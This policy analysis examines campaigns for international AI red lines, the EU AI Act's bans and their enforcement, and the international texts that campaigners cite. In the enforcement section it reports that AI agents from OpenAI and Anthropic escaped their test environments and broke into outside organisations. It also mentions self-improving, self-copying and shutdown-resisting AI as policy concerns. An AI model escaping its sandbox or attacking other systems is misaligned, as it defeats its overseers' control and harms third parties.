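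The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the best-known call for a capability ban, the Statement on Superintelligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), it appeared on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call. The statement is a single sentence and cites no precedent. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

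FLI's announcement relies on the range of signatories and on public opinion. In FLI's poll, 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, according to the copy of the announcement on FLI's website (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). These figures may influence politicians who have to win elections, but they don't show whether China would agree. Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, sidestepped the need for a precedent by denying that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense". He called it a demand for adequate safety measures, which governments routinely impose on other industries.

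Mary Robinson, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both this statement and the Global Call, so their support evidently doesn't depend on whether a campaign cites existing AI bans. The organisers therefore probably chose their arguments based on what they thought would persuade diplomats and the public.

FLI's longer case does use precedents, all from outside AI. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, wants governments to close the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, a proposal he first made in Aguirre (2023). In *Keep the Future Human*, he says humanity has set limits before, on nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons, environmentally destructive processes, human bioengineering and eugenics. These examples vary in strength. The Outer Space Treaty, for instance, bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not ban most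 other space weapons.

Others have used arms control both as evidence that a treaty is possible and as a model for designing one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites "the precedent of prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements" in its preamble. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and in return could use nuclear power. The draft treaty offers a similar bargain by seeking to preserve access to the benefits of AI while preventing superintelligence. No existing AI ban involves such an exchange.

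In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a veteran of nuclear disarmament draws a different lesson from the nuclear age, which is that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists building a technology say it threatens humanity. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition led by online video creators, makes no historical argument. It asks for a global slowdown through international agreements and cites only "a chorus of experts" in support.

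### The September 2026 statement on self-improving AI

When two of the Global Call's organisers returned to the UN with a more specific demand, they argued mostly from urgency. In their statement on recursive self-improvement, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect point out that governments need time to deal with security threats, mass manipulation and human rights violations, and that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond. AI that improved itself would widen that gap. A limit would therefore give governments more time to deal with every other problem, so even people who worry more about manipulation than about losing control have a reason to support it.

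The signatories support their case by citing people who already share their concern. They note that frontier AI companies warn about self-improvement, and that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked companies to limit it. They also welcome a declaration in which more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control. Of the foundations the Global Call cites, the signatories build only on the companies' own limits and leave out the EU AI Act, the UNESCO Recommendation and the weapons treaties.

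The signatories don't name any incident either, though they could have. Two days before the statement, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) linked the growing alarm to recent cyber threats and reported that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. The signatories mention incidents only in their demands, which include swift public reporting and an international capacity to respond, with the means to shut systems down.

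The missing precedents may not mean much, since the Global Call's own text named no AI ban either. The signatories also had little to cite, because none of the laws in the campaign's FAQ prohibits AI from improving itself. Campaigners who ask for "red lines" in general can cite a ban on social scoring as an example, but that ban is much less useful to those who want a limit on AI self-improvement.

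FLI, which signed the statement, made a similar demand on 28 September. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) responded to the heads of government and called for immediate pressure on the companies.

### Does a group's focus predict its precedents?

One might expect groups rooted in human rights to cite AI bans and groups focused on catastrophe to cite arms control. The table compares the main campaigns.

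| Campaign or text | What it would limit | Main support cited |
|---|---|---|
| The Public Voice (2018) | Secret profiling, government scoring | Data protection law |
| Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) | AI that is unsafe or violates rights | Existing AI bans and soft law, American product bans |
| Hickok and colleagues (2026) | AI that violates rights, autonomous weapons | UN texts on AI |
| Facial recognition campaigns | Biometric surveillance | Human rights law |
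| IDAIS (2024) | Five dangerous behaviours and capabilities | Cold War cooperation, weapons conventions |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Building superintelligence | Scientific warnings, public opinion |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Autonomous AI smarter than people | Limits on weapons and bioengineering |
| Statement on self-improvement (2026) | AI that improves itself | Urgency, companies' own limits |

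When campaigns focused on AI catastrophe cite an earlier prohibition as a model, they nearly always choose one on weapons or another technology other than AI. The main exception is the Global Call, which cites both AI bans and weapons treaties.

It works less well for human rights, where only CAIDP regularly argues from AI bans. CAIDP also works on arms control. It says its 2025 recommendations to the General Assembly included red lines for AI that undermines human rights and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It has also asked states to classify "loitering" AI missiles, which circle an area before striking, as weapons of mass destruction.

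Timing explains part of the pattern. The 2018 drafters had no AI bans to cite, and the IDAIS statement came out two days before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Timing doesn't explain the Statement on Superintelligence as well, because it appeared eight months after the Act's bans began to apply. What each group wants to prohibit explains the pattern better. Human-rights groups mostly want bans on certain uses of AI, and most of the AI bans that governments have passed are of that kind. Treaties that forbid states to develop or possess a weapon are a closer match for a group that wants to stop companies from building a dangerous system.

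The two camps are also moving closer together, which may blur the pattern. In September 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Türk had warned of existential risk in a speech to the Human Rights Council. In March 2026, CAIDP and FLI had both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as had ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against superintelligence. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, and forbid designs that allow AI to copy itself or resist shutdown (text in *Say No To Reckless AI*, Stop the Race to Replace Humans). The section with these demands appeals to the principle of human control and cites no AI ban or arms treaty.

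## What do the EU AI Act and national bans prohibit, and are they enforced?

The EU AI Act is the strongest item on the Global Call's list because it is binding law with large fines. The campaign accurately describes some AI applications as "strictly banned" in the EU, although most of the bans have conditions or exceptions. By early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly penalised anyone for violating these bans. The national laws that the campaign's allies cite vary, and some prohibit very little.

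### The eight original bans

Article 5 of the Act lists the AI practices that EU lawmakers considered unacceptable whatever precautions a company takes. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that studies data protection, calls the Act the first law in the world to draw red lines for AI. The table gives the eight bans that lawmakers adopted in 2024.

| Practice | What the ban covers | Main limits |
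|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Social scoring | Rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics | Only if the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment |
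| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will offend | Only if the system relies solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Face scraping | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Targeted collection falls outside the ban |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring traits such as political opinion or sexual orientation from people's bodies | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data remains legal |
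| Real-time remote biometric identification | Police identifying people at a distance in public places as they pass | Searches for certain victims, suspects and threats |

Seven of the eight bans forbid companies from supplying a system for the practice and anyone from using it. The ban on real-time biometric identification covers only use, so a company can still sell the equipment to the police.

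The Act bans social scoring, meaning the use of AI to rate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, only if the score leads to one of two kinds of bad treatment. The treatment must either happen in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A city that moved families down its housing list because of overdue library books would probably break the ban on both counts, but a bank that judges loan applicants by their repayment record usually would not. AI credit scoring that falls outside the ban still counts as high-risk, so companies may sell it only if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

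The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is broader than its supporters suggest because it covers private companies as well as public authorities. The campaign's companion article lists a ban on public social scoring, and the National Law Review also describes a ban on scoring by public authorities. The Commission's 2021 proposal had that limit, but lawmakers removed it.

The ban on real-time biometric identification has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police can start first and request approval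 within 24 hours. The ban is total in a member state until it passes a law allowing exceptions, and fairly weak if that law adopts all of them. The ban does not cover police searches of recorded footage.

Because this ban has exceptions, it is not a red line in the sense of something that nobody may do under any circumstances. The exceptions also help explain why ARTICLE 19 regards the Act as a defeat on biometric surveillance.

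The Act's overall scope limits every ban in Article 5. The Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it is no precedent for limits on autonomous weapons or nuclear command, which are among the Global Call's examples. It also excludes research and testing before a system's release. That exemption could matter for loss of control, because an AI system might escape its developers before release. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the exemption's boundary is unclear. The Commission's guidelines treat in-house development as a form of "putting into service", which the Act covers, while the Act exempts development before release.

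### Fines and the enforcement record

The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, including to systems already on the market. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever figure is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

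Accounts differ on when authorities could start to enforce the bans. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the date as 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gives 2 August 2026, probably because the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply a year before its chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities power to investigate. The difference had little practical effect. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action by early 2026. In May, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), member states were still designating their enforcement authorities.

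Responsibility for enforcement is also split among regulators. Under Ireland's bill, published in February 2026, the central bank would enforce the bans in financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission would enforce them in employment. The media and data protection regulators would each enforce some of the remaining bans. Regulators had already acted against some of the banned practices under data protection law, so Article 5 may not be the reason if a practice disappears from Europe.

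The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, centralised part of this system. It gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose fines. If a leading chatbot broke one of the bans, the case would now normally go to the AI Office rather than a national authority.

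The first formal cases under the Act will probably not involve its bans. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and reached outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as the Act's first test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Office could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

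Those cases would fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another organisation is much closer than social scoring to the dangers described in the Global Call. Yet the EU is dealing with it through duties to assess and reduce risk, and the maximum percentage fine for breaching them is less than half that for breaking a ban. Campaigners could fairly cite this as a gap in Article 5. Someone who doubts the need for red lines could reply that ordinary regulation is already addressing the problem.

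### The 2026 ban on AI-made sexual images

The July 2026 amendment also added two bans to Article 5. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The main target is "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.

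The bans cover both using and supplying AI systems. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so producing it accidentally is not a violation. A company may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not supply a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the conditions for suppliers in full.

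A company breaks the law if it sells a general image generator that lets users easily make fake nudes of real people, even if it never intended this use. Selling even an equally capable model is legal if the company has trained it to refuse such requests, filters its outputs and fixes the workarounds that people report.

The amendment is therefore not a capability ban. Its preamble says the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The duty on suppliers is closest to a behaviour ban, because it depends on whether the system produces the material, but it is not absolute. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The ban on child abuse material also has exceptions for criminal investigations and for experts who test whether a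 system complies.

Even so, this is the part of Article 5 most relevant to anyone who wants to restrict what AI systems do. The Commission had already said in its 2025 guidelines that companies should not sell systems "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way, but the guidelines are not binding. Lawmakers have now put that idea into law for this one category of harm and listed techniques that companies might use to comply, such as cleaning training data and training models to refuse.

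How lawmakers added the bans somewhat supports the foundation claim, at least within the EU. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the new bans to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament. The Commission had not included them in its November 2025 proposal. The Council first put the idea into its negotiating position in March 2026, and the law was complete by July. Lawmakers could move that quickly partly because Article 5 already existed, with its definitions and schedule of fines, and partly because they were already reopening the Act for other reasons.

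The amendment is poor evidence for the momentum claim. Lawmakers justified the new bans by the harm that such images do to women and children, and did not argue that the earlier bans had worked. In the same law, they loosened much of the rest of the Act, including by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that this delays important safeguards.

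It is too early to tell whether the new bans work. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission interprets the law. The same thing happened in 2025, when the Commission published its guidelines on the original bans two days after those bans took effect.

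Shultz, Heumann and colleagues show in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) how hard enforcement may be. They searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Manipulated images of eight women were online at the time. Another 22 members had pages in their name on "gateway" sites that linked directly to AI tools for making such images.

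The search took place before the ban applied, so it does not measure the ban's effect, but the same obstacles will remain. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, which may qualify for the lower cap on fines for small firms. Many of these sites are outside the EU, where European regulators have little reach. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban on supply covers a general-purpose model only if it can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification", so a developer might not be responsible for what others do after retraining its model. Open-weight models would raise the same difficulty for a ban on help with biological weapons.

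### The Commission's annual review

The European Commission must review the list of banned practices every year, and this is the most obvious way to propose adding frontier risks. In its first review, dated 20 May 2026, the Commission found one potential gap, the AI-made sexual material that lawmakers were already preparing to ban. The new bans therefore did not originate in the review.

Few of those consulted wanted more bans. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need for changes, and nine confirmed this in writing, mainly because they had so little experience with the existing bans. Of the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation, just over a tenth proposed new prohibitions. Several respondents wanted a wider ban on emotion recognition, for instance in migration. Others raised addictive design, scams or AI-generated personas that spread political messages.

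One member state made the proposal that came closest to addressing a frontier risk: a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. Offensive hacking is one of the six risk areas raised in the Global Call's workshops. The Commission decided that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger well enough, but it will keep monitoring the issue.

The review records no proposal to ban AI that escapes human control, copies itself or improves itself. The Commission did not list every suggestion, so somebody may have made one. The public consultation also closed in July 2025, two months before the Global Call launched and a year before the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests. The omission is therefore weak evidence of whether the campaign has influenced the Commission.

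The Commission's method makes it hard to add risks such as loss of control to the list of banned practices. It considers a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and if other EU law does not fully address it. A proposal on loss of control could fail the second condition, because providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to manage systemic risks, including risks from models acting autonomously.

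The Commission also looked for evidence in 3,791 AI incidents that an OECD database recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% deserved closer study, and around two-thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 bans or might ban. The Commission set aside incidents that were hypothetical and had caused no harm. That is a reasonable way to find problems with products already in use, but it would miss a catastrophe that has not happened yet, which is what the campaign most wants to prevent. The incidents of summer 2026 could change this by giving the Commission real events to assess. Its next review is due in 2026, although only Parliament and the Council can amend Article 5.

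### The national laws

The campaign's companion article cites three US state measures, a Brazilian bill and Chinese rules. Some of these were not yet final when the article appeared in September 2025.

Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, has applied since 1 January 2026 and forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate against protected groups, according to the National Law Review. It also bars government agencies from social scoring and forbids AI designed to encourage self-harm or crime. Some of these bans cover developing a system as well as supplying or using it, unlike most of the EU's bans. But they depend on the developer's intent, so a company whose system discriminates by accident does not break the ban on discrimination. A ban of this kind would do little about an AI system that behaves in ways its developer never wanted.

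New York's RAISE Act could have been the campaign's best example, because it was the only American measure on the list that came close to banning dangerous frontier models. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The rewritten version dropped the prohibition and instead requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This change from a ban to a transparency law is evidence against the view that such bans are gaining momentum.

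California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. A company may not offer one unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for users the company knows are children. These rules govern how an AI system behaves, but they mostly require precautions rather than ban the product.

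Brazil's Senate approved its bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not passed it when the campaign's allies cited it.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit providers from generating content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. The rules are binding, but their role in censorship makes them awkward for the campaign to cite.

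The National Law Review surveyed American and EU laws and concluded that they generally do not ban AI capabilities. They mostly require disclosure, human oversight and ways to challenge a decision. In their final form, the American laws on the campaign's list fit this description fairly well, though Texas is a partial exception.

### What campaigners can cite this record for

The EU AI Act shows that governments can ban AI practices. The EU's 27 countries outlawed certain practices, set fines large enough to worry the biggest companies, and added to the list of banned practices within two years of the Act's entry into force. Campaigners can also cite the new bans on sexual material to show that lawmakers will hold companies responsible for what a general-purpose system produces when safeguards are missing.

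Campaigners cannot yet cite the Act to show that AI bans work, because none of its bans has been tested in a public enforcement case. They also should not describe it as a ban on dangerous models. Separate EU rules require companies to manage the risks of frontier AI, and neither the 2026 amendment nor the Commission's review added any of those risks to the list of bans. This leaves open whether banning uses of AI makes it more feasible to ban capabilities. Campaigners would do better to cite individual provisions of the national laws, such as the Texan ban on government social scoring, than to present the whole list as red lines.

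## Do the international texts the campaign cites prohibit anything?

None of the international texts that the Global Call and its allies cite imposes a binding ban on any use of AI. The UNESCO Recommendation comes closest in its wording, but it is voluntary. The Council of Europe's treaty would bind states only to consider whether they need bans, and it does not appear to be in force yet. The others are a UN General Assembly resolution, an understanding between two presidents and a set of company promises.

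These texts matter to the precedent argument because the EU AI Act binds only one bloc. To show that rival governments can accept the same limits on AI, campaigners need something those governments have agreed to.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted on 23 November 2021, ends a paragraph about proportionality with the sentence that campaigners rely on: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The drafters used the weaker "should not" here, although two sentences earlier they wrote that the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights".

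The UNESCO sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance defines neither term. A government that runs facial recognition across its capital could say it is preventing crime, and no UNESCO body is responsible for judging that claim. Member states monitor their own policies "according to their specific conditions", while UNESCO offers methods and advice.

Another passage is closer to a call for bans. Under it, public authorities should assess their own existing and proposed AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations, but each government would again judge its own compliance.

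The campaign describes the Recommendation more cautiously than UNESCO did. UNESCO's press release, reproduced in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, says the text "explicitly bans" both uses. Randolph and Rotenberg also write that it "explicitly prohibited" them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines says only that it "explicitly calls for prohibiting" them, which is fair if "should not" counts as a call for prohibition. But the campaign's list of possible red lines includes a prohibition on both uses and adds "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states", so a reader could easily conclude that 193 governments have accepted a ban.

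The record of the negotiations suggests that the text's non-binding status helped so many governments agree to it. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that Russia proposed adding the phrase "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was obvious but accepted it. Delegates then debated how firmly to address businesses and decided not to weaken that passage much, partly because they had just made the text's voluntary character explicit. When Russia and Iran wanted the passage on open data to refer to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, again partly because the text was non-binding.

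Delegates kept some of the stronger wording because it created no legal duty. This is a problem for the claim that the texts provide a foundation for binding rules, because making the language binding would remove one of the features that made it acceptable.

The rapporteur recorded many countries' objections, but none to the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance. The delegations may all have agreed with it, or they may have expected it not to affect what they did at home.

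The figure of 193 members is correct, but it excludes the United States and Israel, which both left UNESCO at the end of 2018. American officials and the Holy See attended the 2021 negotiations only as observers. China and Russia were members. The United States rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, which is also the campaign's deadline for an agreement on red lines. The Recommendation is therefore weaker evidence of what the United States will sign than of what China will sign.

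### The Council of Europe treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its only provision on bans, Article 16(4), requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

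A state could meet this duty without banning anything. Suppose a police force wants to scan the faces of everyone at a demonstration. Article 16(4) requires the government to consider a ban only if it thinks the scanning is incompatible with human rights, and even then it may choose a different remedy. The campaign's companion article is therefore wrong to say that the treaty "includes a moratorium", but Randolph and Rotenberg's more cautious description is accurate.

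The treaty also lets parties choose how to meet its other obligations, which include protecting privacy, equality and human dignity. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that suitable measures may include guidance and other steps that are not legally binding. For private companies, a party may either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, so ratification adds few new restrictions on companies in Europe.

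Three exemptions narrow the treaty further:

- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- National defence is outside its scope altogether, which rules out autonomous weapons and nuclear command.
- Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights or democracy.

The national security exemption matters most for surveillance. During the negotiations, ECNL (2023), a European non-profit that works on civil society law, argued against a blanket exemption. It pointed out that human rights treaties already let governments restrict rights for national security if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. The final wording partly meets this concern because exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law. According to the drafters,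 the treaty also still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. But a government that wants to watch its opponents will probably call them a security threat, and the treaty's own safeguards would then not apply.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines says that the Council of Europe's AI treaty establishes "binding rules for its signatories". But states that sign the treaty aren't bound to carry it out until they ratify it, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. It records only one ratification, by the EU, and no date of entry into force. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe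 (2026).

The EU counts towards the five ratifications but not towards the three that must come from member states, because it is not a member state. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. It would have needed the fifth by the end of August to take effect by 1 December 2026. Four ratifications are still missing from the database, so the only AI treaty the campaign cites seems unlikely to bind anybody by the end of 2026.

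The treaty may still be useful as a structure for adding bans later. Its preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and once it is in force, its parties will meet regularly and can consider additions. They might, for example, negotiate a protocol that bans social scoring by public authorities. This possibility supports the foundation claim better than anything about bans in the treaty's current text. China would be hard to include, however, because a state that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help draft the treaty can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

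### General Assembly resolution 78/265

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote on 21 March 2024. UN News (2024) reported that the United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the resolution. The campaign's website does not mention it, though Randolph and Rotenberg cite it as support for red lines.

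The resolution is mostly about using AI for economic and social development. The passage on limits, which the think tank IISD quotes, calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using two kinds of AI system: those that nobody could operate without breaking international human rights law, and those that create "undue risks" for people's rights.

Very few systems would meet the first description. Facial recognition software wouldn't, because police can operate it lawfully to find a lost child, even though they could also use it to track every protester in a city. The second description is broader, but the resolution names no prohibited use and appoints nobody to decide which risks are undue. It also doesn't cover military AI.

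The resolution is not binding, and states must already obey the human rights treaties they have joined, so the passage on unlawful systems mostly restates an existing duty. It matters because governments applied that duty to AI and told companies to respect it too. ARTICLE 19 and other civil society groups strongly commended the wording in a joint statement, in part because it addressed others besides states.

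Like the Recommendation, the resolution shows that nearly every government will endorse limits stated in terms of human rights. It is weaker evidence that they would agree to red lines, which have to identify the conduct they forbid.

### The US–China understanding on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account matched on this point. The presidents did not sign a treaty, define any terms or set out means of verification.

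In one of its three descriptions of this understanding, the Global Call for AI Red Lines says that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In another, it says that AI "should never make decisions over the use of nuclear weapons". Both are reasonable paraphrases, although "never" is the campaign's word.

The third citation overstates what the two countries agreed. The campaign's proposed red line would prohibit giving AI either launch authority or "critical command-and-control decisions", and the campaign says in a note that the two countries have already agreed to this principle. Their agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system might judge that a radar signal is an incoming missile and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject it. A human would still decide whether to launch, as the two governments agreed, but AI would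 already have made a critical decision.

Other nuclear powers had not joined a common agreement by June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts that the UN Secretary-General was still urging all nuclear-armed states that month to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use.

Outsiders also have no obvious way to check compliance, since both countries keep the details of nuclear command secret.

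### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to manage severe risks from their most advanced models, and others joined later. Of the five texts, only these commitments deal directly with frontier AI. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and the campaign quotes this commitment accurately.

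Each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether its precautions are adequate. One company might set the threshold at a model that can give a novice any serious help with a biological weapon, while another might set it at a model that can guide the novice through the whole process. Either company could still release a model that crossed its threshold if it believed its filters would block dangerous requests.

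The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The campaign's website does not quote this stronger promise. It is close to a capability ban, although each company decides whether the ban applies to the model it wants to release.

The promise to write thresholds down is the easiest to check. The campaign points out that several leading companies have adopted safety frameworks, so they have done at least part of what they promised. But a published framework does not show that a company would abandon a profitable model. The commitments also have no penalties, and a company can revise its thresholds as its models improve.

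The Seoul commitments are a reasonable source of technical ideas for a treaty, but they are poor evidence that governments can agree to one, because companies made them. It is also easier for a company to accept a limit that it wrote and can change than one that a rival government helps to enforce.

### Campaigners' claims compared with the texts

| Text | Claim | What the text provides | Is the claim accurate? |
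|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | It "explicitly calls for prohibiting" social scoring and mass surveillance (Global Call for AI Red Lines) | AI "should not be used" for either; voluntary | Roughly |
| UNESCO Recommendation | It "explicitly prohibited" both (Randolph and Rotenberg) | As above | Overstated |
| Council of Europe treaty | It sets "binding rules for its signatories" (Global Call for AI Red Lines) | Duties for states that ratify, once the treaty is in force | Only after ratification |
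| Council of Europe treaty | It "includes a moratorium" (the campaign's companion article) | A duty to assess whether one is needed | No |
| Resolution 78/265 | It calls on states to "cease the use" of AI that cannot comply with human rights law (Randolph and Rotenberg) | The same, as a recommendation | Yes |
| US–China understanding | AI "should never make decisions" on nuclear use (Global Call for AI Red Lines) | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nearly |
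| US–China understanding | The two countries agreed not to delegate "critical command-and-control decisions" (Global Call for AI Red Lines) | Nothing beyond the decision to use the weapons | Overstated |
| Seoul commitments | Companies pledged to "set out thresholds" (Global Call for AI Red Lines) | The same; each company sets its own | Yes |

Most of the overstatements present a recommendation, or a duty to consider something, as a prohibition. A diplomat who read about the treaty's "moratorium" and then looked up the text might trust the rest of the argument less, even where it is sound.

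### Can soft law become binding?

Campaigners can reply that these texts shouldn't be dismissed for not being binding, because soft law often comes before binding law. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not a treaty, but in 1966 states turned much of it into two binding covenants. UNESCO's members expected that AI norms might develop similarly, writing in the Recommendation that norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations".

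Wording on AI has already moved from soft law into a treaty. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, which is part of a non-binding recommendation. The Council of Europe treaty uses the revised definition, which its drafters chose partly to help countries harmonise their rules. The treaty opened for signature less than a year after the revision. This supports the foundation claim, although it is much easier for a government to agree on a definition than to give up a surveillance system.

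There is less evidence that the UNESCO sentence has led to binding bans. The European Commission proposed the best-known ban on social scoring, now in the EU AI Act, in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. The Recommendation therefore cannot have inspired the proposal, though it may have helped the ban survive until the Act became law.

Universal adoption is also useful because critics of a government's social scoring system can quote a text that the same government approved. That government will find it harder to dismiss the norm as a Western idea if China, Russia and most of Africa and Asia endorsed it too. Later negotiators can also start with a sentence that nobody openly opposed. The AI Act offers none of these advantages outside Europe.

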